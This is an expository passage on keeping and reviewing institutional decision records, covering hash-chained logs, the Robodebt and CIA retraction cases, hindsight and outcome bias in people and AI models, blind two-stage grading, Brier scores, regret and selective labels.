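Anyone who recalculates the first hash will get 90, although the log shows 30. If the forger replaces the 30 with 90, the second hash no longer fits, and correcting that one breaks the third. A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all three, and the new chain will look consistent. Only someone who kept a copy of the original last hash, 58, will notice the change. The clerk should therefore send the latest hash to people outside the clerk's control, such as all five members and an auditor. Without an outside copy, a forger could also remove the last entry unnoticed.

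The toy rule is too weak for real use, because changing 60 to 160 would leave every hash the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code, and nobody has published two different texts with the same code. The method can detect a change but can't identify who made it or recover the original text, so the institution still needs a backup.

A log can store the hash of a document instead of the document. The institution can then delete a transcript on schedule without breaking the chain, and use the hash to check whether a copy that turns up later is genuine. American regulations and the Australian guidance both require agencies to protect records from unauthorised changes, but neither prescribes this method.

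### Robodebt and the limits of an intact record

A log can be used to prove that its entries are unaltered (integrity), but not that nothing important is missing (completeness). If the clerk never enters the dissenter's 60 per cent, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage an incomplete record can do. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used simple automation, not modern AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The process divided a person's annual income, as reported to the tax office, equally across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

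Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The process would therefore count A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight without work. If the person couldn't show otherwise, the department demanded money back. Canberra Daily reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019.

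In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that this kind of averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a Royal Commission later found that the proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

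In early 2017, after public criticism of the scheme, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The Department of Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its first response. Its lawyers then wrote new advice that defended the use of averaging as a last resort. The lawyer responsible felt pressure to "meet the departmental business need", according to *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023).

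The Ombudsman eventually received both pieces of advice, with an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed its plans. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false and that the department had deliberately withheld the original 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood. The Ombudsman therefore had the advice without the question the lawyers had been asked. A reviewer can be left in the same position when an institution keeps an AI's output but loses the prompt.

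In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It didn't refer the case for prosecution because there wasn't enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. It also found that another official had misled colleagues in 2015, and that four other people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

The Ombudsman's published report then left out further doubts held by the investigators themselves. The Canberra Times reports that the acting Ombudsman's staff were unconvinced by the department's legal advice. Their draft questioned whether the scheme was lawful, but InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the final version did not.

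Another warning, from the law firm Clayton Utz, never got beyond a draft. Social Services sought the firm's advice in 2018, after a tribunal had ruled against averaging in one case. Neilson reports that the department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and that there is no record of how it decided this. The department's secretary said she first learned of the advice in November 2019. Social Services also didn't pass the advice on promptly to Human Services. The Royal Commission thought the advice should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, sooner. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone gave no proper legal basis for the debts, and the government then stopped relying on it.

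Hashing the 2014 advice would have proved that nobody had altered it, but would not have helped an Ombudsman who didn't know the advice existed. To find an omission, someone needs to know what the file should contain or compare it with a separate source. If five members must each file a note and there are only four notes, one is clearly missing. An auditor who compared the department's invoices with its legal advice could have found a payment to Clayton Utz with no matching final advice.

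The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended several checks of this kind. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they decided not to. Proposals to ministers should include any advice on whether the proposal needs a change in the law. The Ombudsman should log all communications with a department under investigation, which creates a second record that the department doesn't control. These measures make it harder to hide written advice, but they can't recover an objection that a junior lawyer was afraid to write down.

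### Correcting a record without erasing it

Uncorrected mistakes in a record mislead later readers, but if someone simply replaces the text, readers can't tell what the institution believed when it acted. The Royal Commission handled this well when it found mistakes in its own report, published on 7 July 2023. Four days later, it published a corrected edition with a list of the changes.

A dated amendment, as in the decision record template, follows the same method. It should give the new wording, the reason and the names of those who asked for and checked the change, and the clerk should mark the original as corrected. In a tamper-evident log, the amendment is a new entry that refers to the old one. Everyone who received the original should receive the amendment too, since a correction in the archive doesn't help someone who relies on an old copy. For the panel's minutes, it might read:

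> Amendment 1, 3 March. This amendment adds a dissent omitted from the minutes: "One member put the risk of failure at 60%, because new sites lack experienced staff." The source is minute 34 of the recording. The dissenter requested the amendment, and the chair checked it. The original minutes remain on file.

An institution that withdraws a whole document needs to explain more. It may have found that a fact was false, that the work broke a professional standard, or that the author had an improper motive. The reason matters to later readers because a false figure may leave the rest of the argument sound, while an improper motive casts doubt on all of it. The notice should identify the passages at fault and include the authors' reply if they disagree. Withdrawing a reasonable forecast just because events turned out differently would be outcome bias.

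### The CIA's retractions

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 intelligence products from the past decade. It said they fell short of the profession's analytic standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the intelligence agencies, had selected them from hundreds of reports, and an internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion.

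The agency published redacted versions of three of them, which covered women's role in white extremist violence (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020).

| What a later reader needs | What the announcement provided |
|---|---|
| The documents affected | Titles and dates for 3 of the 19 |
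| The original text | Redacted versions of those 3 |
| Whether each was retracted or revised | Nothing |
| The reason | A general one for all 19, without passages or examples |
| Who decided | The director, after two reviews |
| The analysts' reply or any dissent | Nothing |

The announcement clearly identifies who decided, and publishing three of the texts lets outsiders form their own opinion. But it doesn't explain which sentences broke which standard. The CIA may have given its own staff fuller reasons, and secrecy may prevent it from naming some of the other 16 products. The agency could still have explained its objections to the three it published.

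Brian O'Neill, a retired senior intelligence officer, read those three and concluded in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, that the agency hadn't made its case. He found that they stated clear judgements, cited evidence and didn't recommend policy. In his view, choosing a politically sensitive subject isn't evidence of bias, because analysts study what policymakers ask about. He accepts that agencies should enforce their standards, but thinks such reviews belong inside the profession. He fears that analysts will learn from a public retraction which conclusions bring punishment, and will then hedge more and avoid contentious judgements.

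Curlee shares this fear and sees the retractions as part of a wider campaign that included dismissals and the loss of security clearances. The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee agrees that an earlier review found real problems in the agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections.

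Neither critic measures how analysts' writing has changed since February. The Federal Reserve's transcripts make the critics' fear plausible, since members voiced less disagreement once they expected the transcripts to be published. But the members only had to worry about being read, whereas an analyst may now fear losing a job over a report from ten years ago. Researchers with access to the CIA's files could test whether the fear is justified by comparing how often analysts hedged or dissented before and after the retractions, on sensitive subjects and on routine ones. A fall in candour mainly on the sensitive subjects would support the critics.

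Curlee proposes that Congress require a written explanation for every retraction or substantive revision, notice to its intelligence committees and the preservation of any dissents. Directors could still overrule their analysts, "but not in the dark". These requirements would fill most of the gaps in the table, although a director could satisfy the demand for an explanation with another general sentence about objectivity. The law would work better if it also required the explanation to cite the faulty passages and gave the analysts a right of reply.

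## Adding the outcome and reviewing the decision fairly

An intact record shows a reviewer what the panel believed when it approved the programme. Someone then has to add the outcome, and knowing it changes how people read all the earlier entries.

The clerk should write the outcome entry on the date the members set for checking the forecast. The entry should apply the members' definition of failure and give the source of the result and the date the institution learned it. It should leave the causes to the reviewers, as in "The programme missed its target; quarterly report, 9 December". An entry such as "The programme failed because of weak staffing" mixes the result with a theory that favours the dissenter. If the definition turns out to be ambiguous, someone who made no forecast should decide whether the programme failed.

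### How an outcome changes people's judgement

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students to read a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and to estimate the chances of four possible endings. One group didn't learn how the conflict ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different ending was the true one.

| Ending | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate when told it had happened |
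|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each ending looked more likely to the people who believed it had happened. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated it more likely than did people who had never heard it.

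Researchers often report such differences as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In 2021 Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's further experiment with 890 people and found an effect of about 0.6. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies of hindsight bias, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of those who don't.

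Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied outcome bias in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from clearly correct to inexcusable. In one case, a surgeon offered a man with chest pain an operation that would relieve the pain and probably add five years to his life, but killed 8 per cent of patients. Students rated decisions more highly when the operation succeeded than when the patient died, even though the surgeon knew the same facts in both versions. In later experiments, students who said outcomes shouldn't count still let them affect their ratings. A 2023 replication by Feldman's group, with 692 people, found an effect size of about 0.8.

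Knowing the outcome also affects how professional reviewers judge a decision. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. A hospital that used these reviewers would have criticised some anaesthetists because of the outcome rather than the care they gave.

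### Which remedies help

Warnings about hindsight bias have done little to reduce it. Fischhoff found in 1977 that neither telling people about the bias nor urging them to work harder eliminated it. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a flood precaution, which was justified only if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who judged beforehand, 24 per cent wanted the precaution, while 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had followed called the city negligent for not taking it. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no clear difference.

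Making people think about what else could have happened helps more. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write one reason why each possible diagnosis might be right. But the exercise must be easy. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased the bias, apparently because those who struggled to think of ten concluded that the real outcome had been inevitable.

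The most relevant evidence for institutions that keep forecasts comes from two experiments by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes both and repeats them with AI models. In one, people estimated the chance of an accident before learning whether it had happened. Those who would later hear bad news gave similar estimates to those who would hear neutral news. Afterwards, those who had learned of an accident judged it to have been more likely, and the person responsible to be more negligent and more deserving of punishment. The effect sizes ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, even though people had committed to an estimate minutes earlier.

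In the other experiment, each person saw both versions, with and without the accident, before judging either. The effects became small for everything except blame and punishment. Reviewers can make a similar comparison by asking what grade they would give the same decision if it had turned out well.

A written forecast therefore exposes the bias without preventing it. It can correct a member's false memory of the original 0.15, but the member may still think the panel was careless. Written reasons may help reduce the bias. In 1987 Martin Davies found that people who reread the thoughts they had noted before learning a result showed less hindsight bias. This gives some support to decision journals that include reasons, although his participants were judging the results of psychology experiments and had no reputation at stake.

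### The after-action review

The US Army's 1993 guide to after-action reviews of training exercises describes four stages.

1. *Planning.* Before the exercise, the leader decides what the unit is meant to achieve, who will observe it and when the review will take place.
2. *Preparation.* Observers note what people do and when. They then choose the events most worth discussing and put them in order.
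3. *Discussion.* The leader explains the rules, restates the plan and asks open questions, so that participants reconstruct events themselves. Anyone may speak, whatever their rank.
4. *Follow-up.* The leader turns the conclusions into new training or changed procedures, and checks that they happen.

The discussion covers what was supposed to happen, what happened, what was right or wrong about it, and how to do the task differently next time. The guide tells leaders not to treat the review as a critique or use it to grade success or failure. Participants usually go through events in order, which helps them see what each person knew at each point.

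A committee has no observers with notebooks, so it should answer the first question from the decision record. The four members who approved the programme may remember always having doubts about staffing, but their notes show that none of them mentioned it before the premortem. The committee can then discuss a useful question, such as why they read the pilot report without asking who had worked at the pilot sites.

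Two meta-analyses suggest that such reviews work well for training. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. In 2021 Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average improvement of 0.79. This means the average person or team that held a review did better than roughly 75 to 79 per cent of those that didn't.

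Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that reviews had similar benefits for teams and individuals, in simulations and real work, and inside and outside medicine. Reviews worked better when their focus matched their purpose, for example when a team meant to improve as a team discussed its performance as a team. A facilitator and a clear structure also seemed to help. Keiser and Arthur examined these kinds of features more closely, along with objective records such as video, and found that the value of each depended on the others and on the setting. Neither analysis identifies one best format.

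Most of the underlying studies concerned tasks that people repeat and that give fairly quick results. A surgical team can compare this week's resuscitation with next week's, but the panel has few chances to try again, and each programme differs from the last. The studies also measured whether people performed better afterwards, not whether they judged the earlier decision fairly, and a team could improve after a review that blamed the wrong person.

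### Grading the decision before opening the outcome

The only sure way to keep an outcome from influencing a decision's grade is to grade the decision before seeing the outcome. Some forensic laboratories already have examiners describe a mark from a crime scene before they see the suspect's fingerprint. An institution can likewise review a decision in two stages.

Before the first stage, the clerk copies everything the panel had on the day of the vote, and nothing later, into a sealed file. Two or three reviewers who don't know the outcome read it separately. Each writes a grade, the reasons for it and their own estimate of the chance of failure. The clerk logs these before the reviewers discuss them.

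In the second stage, the clerk opens the outcome entry. Each reviewer either keeps the grade or changes it, and explains any change in writing. Both grades stay in the record. The reviewers then meet the panel for an after-action review, because panel members may know things that nobody wrote down.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI systems that make clinical decisions, uses a grading scale that suits this purpose. The researchers split 300 cases into 1,298 checkpoints and showed the AI only the evidence available at each one. Based on that evidence, each decision is graded as acceptable, suboptimal but defensible, or unacceptable. A decision can be unacceptable even if it harmed no one, and it doesn't have to match what the real doctors chose to be acceptable. Potential harm and the correctness of the final diagnosis are scored separately, so a lucky final diagnosis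 cannot raise the grade for a reckless step.

On this scale, a reviewer might grade the panel's approval as suboptimal but defensible. The members stated their threshold and answered the dissent, but they didn't test whether four weeks of training could replace experience. If the programme fails and the reviewer wants to lower the grade to unacceptable, the reviewer's explanation for the change matters.

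| Reason for lowering the grade | Does it justify the change? |
|---|---|
| "The staffing plan was in the file, and I missed page 6." | Yes. The panel had the information |
| "The panel could have had the training trial's results by asking for them." | Yes, if the panel could have learned before the vote that they existed |
| "A new employer opened nearby in May and hired half the staff." | No, unless there were signs of it before the vote |
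| "A sound decision wouldn't have ended this badly." | No. This is outcome bias |

Reviewers can check that a grade is fair by asking whether the same discovery would have lowered it if the programme had succeeded. Missing page 6 would have been a mistake whether the programme succeeded or failed.

Reviewing only failures also gives away the outcome, because everyone who receives a sealed file knows the decision failed. The institution should review all decisions above a certain size, or a random sample that includes successes. Successes also need review because a good outcome may not be due to the decision. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* warns that a vet who treats a paralysed dog and sees it walk again may credit the treatment, although the dog might have recovered without it.

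After a well-known disaster, the institution may not find a qualified reviewer who doesn't already know the outcome. An outsider from another region may be the best choice. Failing that, reviewers can grade the decision as if it had turned out well and again as if it had turned out badly, and the record should state that they knew the real outcome.

Outcomes can contain information about the quality of a decision, which is a reasonable objection to hiding them. Suppose programmes approved by careful panels fail 20 per cent of the time and those approved by careless panels fail 40 per cent of the time. A failure then doubles the odds that the panel was careless. Baron and Hershey argued in 1992 that outcomes can be fair evidence when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. But a reviewer who can read the panel's estimates, reasons and replies has much less need to infer from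 the result how careful the panel was. The outcome is therefore most useful when the record is thin, and the second stage still allows reviewers to consider it.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure on institutional decisions. Its first stage removes the outcome's effect on the original grade as long as the seal holds, but it doesn't make reviewers competent, and they may still share the panel's blind spots. The procedure also takes more time than an ordinary review, so it suits decisions that were expensive or that the institution will face again.

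The final report needs a check too, because its wording can reintroduce hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find biased passages in news, lists telltale phrases such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known". It also describes writers citing early warnings while omitting the uncertainty around them, which is harder to spot. A fair report can still conclude that the critics were right, as long as it explains why informed people disagreed at the time.

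### When an AI reviews the decision

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to use on every decision, and a fresh session starts without information about how the programme went. But once a model is given the outcome, it can show hindsight effects like those found in people.

Almeida and colleagues repeated the experiments with four AI models, asking each for 100 sets of answers. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 all rated the bad outcome as more likely, and the person as more blameworthy, when told that the outcome had happened. The effect sizes (*d*) ranged from 1.4 to 6.0, while the largest among people was 0.8. Part of this gap may arise because the models' answers varied about half as much as people's, and halving the standard deviation doubles *d* even if the averages differ by the same amount. That could account for the smallest effects but not the largest. The fourth model, Gemini Pro, gave only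 28 valid sets of answers, too few to tell much.

Showing the models both outcomes together had mixed results. The outcome no longer affected GPT-4's judgements of probability and negligence, but GPT-4 still assigned more blame when the outcome was bad. Claude 2.1's judgements of negligence shifted less than before but still a lot, and most of the effects on Llama 2 grew. All four models date from 2023, so these results show what can go wrong but not how much current models are affected.

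Newer evidence comes from medicine. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites work by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues from the same year in which models' clinical judgements changed when they were given a patient's complete timeline, including later events. Hindsight can also influence a model that is not given those events. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had four models diagnose the same 1,053 emergency patients from different descriptions.

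| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| A reconstruction of what was known on arrival | 25.4% |
| A summary of the kind used to test medical AI | 39.7% |
| The history in the hospital's discharge report | 45.3% |

The summary and the discharge history both came from notes written after doctors knew the diagnosis. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap unchanged. A writer who knows the answer may mention the symptoms that point to it and leave out those that don't. Some of the gap may not come from hindsight, because the hospital's data did not include doctors' bedside notes, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Even so, deleting the word "failed" from a summary written after the programme failed doesn't make it a blind file, so the reviewer needs the original documents.

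Selecting documents afterwards causes the same problem. In 33 cases from *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), researchers added one new fact to what an AI already knew about a patient. When they chose the fact most useful in hindsight, the AI's next diagnosis was right 39 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on when they added it, against 3 to 9 per cent with a comparison fact. A sealed file containing only the staffing plan and the dissent would make failure look obvious in much the same way, so it must also include the pilot report and everything else the panel had.

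A model may also know how events turned out because it read about them in training. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested 15 models on this by giving them economic data exactly as it stood in a particular month and asking what would happen next. Some prompts included the date and others didn't. For each version, Jia calculated how much more often a model made pessimistic forecasts in crisis months, such as late 2008, than in calm years:

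effect of the date = (crisis − calm, with the date) − (crisis − calm, without it)

Both versions contained the same data, so a positive result suggests that the date prompted the model to use what it had learned about the period in training. The effect appeared in all six 2026 models and four of the five 2025 models, but in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When Jia put a false date on the data, the affected models' forecasts tended to follow that date. For example, forecasts became more pessimistic when Jia labeled calm figures as coming from a crisis month.

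The test concerned economic forecasts. A small panel's programme is unlikely to appear in a model's training data, but events that affected the programme may. If a file shows that a panel approved a series of public events in February 2020, a model trained on data about the pandemic that followed may mark the panel down for ignoring the risk of infection. Removing the date helps but isn't enough, because models can sometimes infer it from the rest of the file.

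Asking the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. *ExAnte*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, found that models often used later knowledge even when told to reason from an earlier date. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested similar instructions on decisions such as loans and promotions. It compared a model's answers when it was given the applicant's race and gender with its answers when it wasn't. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without this information more than doubled the average difference, and asking the smaller model Qwen quadrupled it.

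Putting the question to a fresh copy of the same model, without the sensitive details, did work. A human reviewer who knows that the programme failed cannot consult a version of themselves who doesn't. Christian and Mazor tested race, gender and users' opinions, not outcomes, but the method should also work for outcomes if the copy really lacks that information.

The AI reviewer should start in a new session with web search turned off and no stored memory of earlier work, or only memory from before the vote. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) shows how a system can search only old documents and still draw on a history of later queries. If staff have spent months asking the same assistant about the failing programme, restoring the original file won't make that assistant a blind reviewer.

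A model whose training ended before the outcome is also safer. Jia could compare measured knowledge cutoffs with the developers' stated dates for seven models. Five cutoffs were earlier than stated, one matched, and one was a month later, so leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the outcome seems sensible. Many current models may qualify for reviewing last year's decisions. For older decisions, the institution may have to choose between a strong model whose training ended after the outcome and an older, weaker one.

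The institution can also measure directly how much knowing the outcome biases the AI reviewer. The clerk makes three versions of the file, identical except that one gives no outcome, one reports failure and one reports success. The AI grades each version 20 times in separate sessions, from 0 for unacceptable to 2 for acceptable. Suppose the average grades are 1.5 without an outcome, 0.9 with failure and 1.6 with success. Changing the reported outcome from failure to success raises the average by 0.7, so the institution should rely on the 1.5 given without an outcome. If the three averages are close, it can place more trust in grades the AI gives when it knows the outcome. A person should still check the AI's reasons, because consistent grades can be wrong, and the invented outcome must stay out of the real record.

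### Scoring the panel's forecasts

Besides grading the decision, reviewers can score the forecasts. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, is the squared gap between a forecast and the result:

score = (forecast chance of failure − result)²

The result counts as 1 if the programme fails and 0 if it succeeds. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever the result.

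| Forecast | Chance of failure | Score if the programme fails | Score if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Median of the panel | 0.15 | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| AI adviser | 0.12 | 0.7744 | 0.0144 |

If the programme fails, the dissenter's score will look far better than the others'. But if a forecast of a 0.15 chance of failure was exactly right, the programme would still fail about three times in twenty, and each time the dissenter would get the better score despite having made the worse forecast.

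To see how much one failure should change a reader's mind, suppose that either the dissenter's 0.60 or the median's 0.15 was the right estimate. A failure was four times as likely under the first as under the second:

0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

The failure therefore favours the dissenter's estimate by 4 to 1. A reader multiplies this by the odds they gave before learning the outcome. If they thought the dissenter's estimate was as likely to be right as the median, they should now favour it by 4 to 1. If they began at 1 to 4 against the dissenter, perhaps because four colleagues disagreed, they end at even odds:

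(1 ÷ 4) × 4 = 1

Success would count against the dissenter, though less strongly than failure would count in the dissenter's favour. The dissenter put the chance of success at 0.40, while the median estimate was 0.85, so the same sceptical reader would move from odds of 1 to 4 against the dissenter to about 1 to 8.5. Neither outcome would be enough to call the dissenter vindicated or refuted.

More forecasts would help. If two similar programmes failed for unrelated reasons, and the dissenter had put the probability of failure at 0.60 for both while the median forecast was 0.15, the evidence would favour the dissenter by 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. Programmes that share a budget, a manager or a local economy tend to fail together, so the second failure usually adds less evidence than this. A member's average score over many decisions is more informative, provided the institution compares members on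 the same questions, because someone who forecasts only easy cases will have a good average.

The scores also don't measure whether the vote was right. The estimate of 0.15 was below the panel's threshold of 0.20, so if that estimate was reasonable, approval was a reasonable decision however the programme turned out.

Reviewers can often learn more from the dissenter's written reasons than from the score. If the programme failed because a software supplier collapsed, and trained staff at the new sites performed as well as those in the pilot, the dissenter was wrong to blame inexperience, even though the forecast scored well. If the programme succeeded only because managers moved experienced people from other sites at the last minute, the dissenter had identified a real danger despite the bad score.

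## Separating regret from bad luck and writing lessons

A forecast score measures how accurate the panel's estimates were. Regret measures what the panel lost, or could have expected to lose, by choosing one option instead of another:

ex post regret = payoff of the best option in the world that occurred − payoff obtained

ex ante regret = expected payoff of the best option on the information then available − expected payoff of the option chosen

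If the panel's programme fails, the members' ex post regret is 0 − (−40) = 40, because they had valued failure at −40 and refusal at 0. If it succeeds, no other option would have done better, so their ex post regret is 0.

Ex ante regret is the same whether the programme fails or succeeds, but it depends on whose estimate of the risk the reviewer uses.

| Estimate used | Chance of failure | Ex ante regret from approving | Ex ante regret from refusing |
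|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 0.12 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Median of all five | 0.15 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean of all five | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The dissenter's | 0.60 | 20.0 | 0 |

By the median, the panel chose the better option and was unlucky. By the mean, it made a small mistake. A reviewer who can pick the rule after the failure can therefore reach either verdict, so the panel should choose one before the vote and give its reason. If the panel chose no rule, the reviewer should report both results. A fair entry might read:

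> The programme failed, and ex post regret was 40. Ex ante regret was 0 using the median estimate of 0.15, but would have been 1.0 using the mean of 0.22. The panel chose the median before the vote so that one mistaken figure could not decide the matter.

An ex ante regret of zero doesn't prove that the members were careful. Each of the five voted in line with their own estimate, so each has zero ex ante regret by that estimate, as would someone who had guessed. The reviewers who read the sealed file before learning the outcome can provide a better test. If they put the chance of failure at 0.30, approval had an expected value of −5, and the panel's ex ante regret by their estimate is 5.0.

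### What more information would have been worth

A formula connects the two kinds of regret. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, use a version of it to study AI agents:

expected ex post regret = ex ante regret + value of perfect information

The value of perfect information is how much better the panel would do, on average, if it could learn the outcome before choosing. With a 15 per cent chance of failure, a panel that knew the outcome would approve only the successes, for an average of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Without that knowledge, its best choice is worth 2.5, so the information is worth 6.0. Approving leads to an ex post regret of 40 in 15 per cent of cases, which also averages 6.0. The median therefore gives 6.0 = 0 + 6.0, and the mean gives 8.8 = 1.0 + 7.8. Under either rule, most of the panel's expected regret came from not knowing the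 outcome.

Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to a language model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves. Over 3,194 decisions, expected regret fell only from 0.68 to 0.58 when the model reasoned before moving. That total obscures a larger change in its two parts, as regret from acting against its own beliefs fell from 0.47 to 0.27 while regret from uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.31. The estimates are rough, since the values inferred after reasoning predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in states they hadn't been fitted to.

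No panel can get perfect information, but the dissenter had suggested a way to get some of it, by trying two new sites first. Suppose such a trial would warn of half of all failures and never raise a false alarm. It is worth 3.0 by the median, because it avoids half of the expected loss of 6.0, and 3.4 by the mean, because it makes a programme that the panel should otherwise refuse worth starting. If the trial costs 1.0, it ranks above both immediate approval and refusal under either rule. The panel's ex ante regret for approving at once then rises from 0 to 2.0 by the median, and from 1.0 to 3.4 by the mean.

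The reviewer should therefore list the options used in the calculation, including only those the panel considered or could reasonably have thought of at the time. In this case, the failure to consider a trial matters more than the argument over median and mean.

### Sound decisions, bad outcomes and lucky successes

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who uses an AI to help examine a photograph of a patient's skin. The visible signs most often indicate melanoma, a dangerous cancer, but this patient turns out to have psoriasis. Marking the doctor wrong ignores that melanoma was the most reasonable belief given the evidence. Even if psoriasis had been more likely, following up on the possible melanoma could still have been right, because missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

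Outcomes can measure the quality of decisions under some conditions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives the example of a decision-maker with suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A panel that approves three programmes a year is far from meeting those conditions. Its reviewers also have to resist outcome bias, which *Twin-2K-500* (2025) found again when it repeated Baron and Hershey's surgery question. They should therefore record the grade and the outcome separately, which gives four cases.

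| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | "The decision was sound and the programme worked." Check whether it worked for the reasons the panel gave, and keep the procedure | "The decision was sound and the programme failed." Add the failure to the count for similar programmes, and don't change a rule because of this case alone |
| **Unsound decision** | "The programme worked although nobody read the staffing plan." Correct the fault as if the programme had failed | "Nobody read the staffing plan, and the programme failed." Correct the fault, but blame it for the failure only if there is evidence that it caused the failure |

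A lucky success is the hardest to catch because nobody asks for a review. The users are satisfied, and the people who know the plan went unread have little reason to mention it. The next panel may even copy the approach because it worked.

Suppose an institution makes 70 sound decisions and 30 unsound ones, and that 20 per cent of the sound decisions and 40 per cent of the unsound ones fail. It will have 14 failures after sound decisions and 12 after unsound ones. If it reviews only failures, more than half of its reviews will concern sound decisions, and it will never examine the 18 unsound decisions that succeeded. A random sample of 15 of the 74 successes would, on average, include three or four of those unsound decisions. Reviewing even these few can uncover a fault before it does any damage.

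### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) opens with a diner who orders spaghetti and may never learn whether the risotto was better. An investor who chooses between two listed shares can look up both prices later, but most decisions are more like the diner's. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) treats regret as the difference between two potential outcomes, the costs under two decision rules in the same circumstances. An institution normally sees only one of them.

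The panel could calculate an ex post regret of 40 because its members had agreed that refusal was worth exactly 0. Had they refused, they wouldn't know whether the programme would have succeeded, so their ex post regret could be 10 or 0. The supplier committee has a similar problem even though it signed a contract. It knows that its supplier went bankrupt, but not how the second bidder would have performed.

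This gives cautious people a reason to refuse, because everyone can see a failed approval, while a wrongful refusal leaves no trace except perhaps a disappointed applicant.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a past decision determines which cases get a "label", meaning a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, auditing and wildlife conservation. In medicine, a version called verification bias occurs when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that a 1983 paper showed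 this can distort estimates of diagnostic accuracy.

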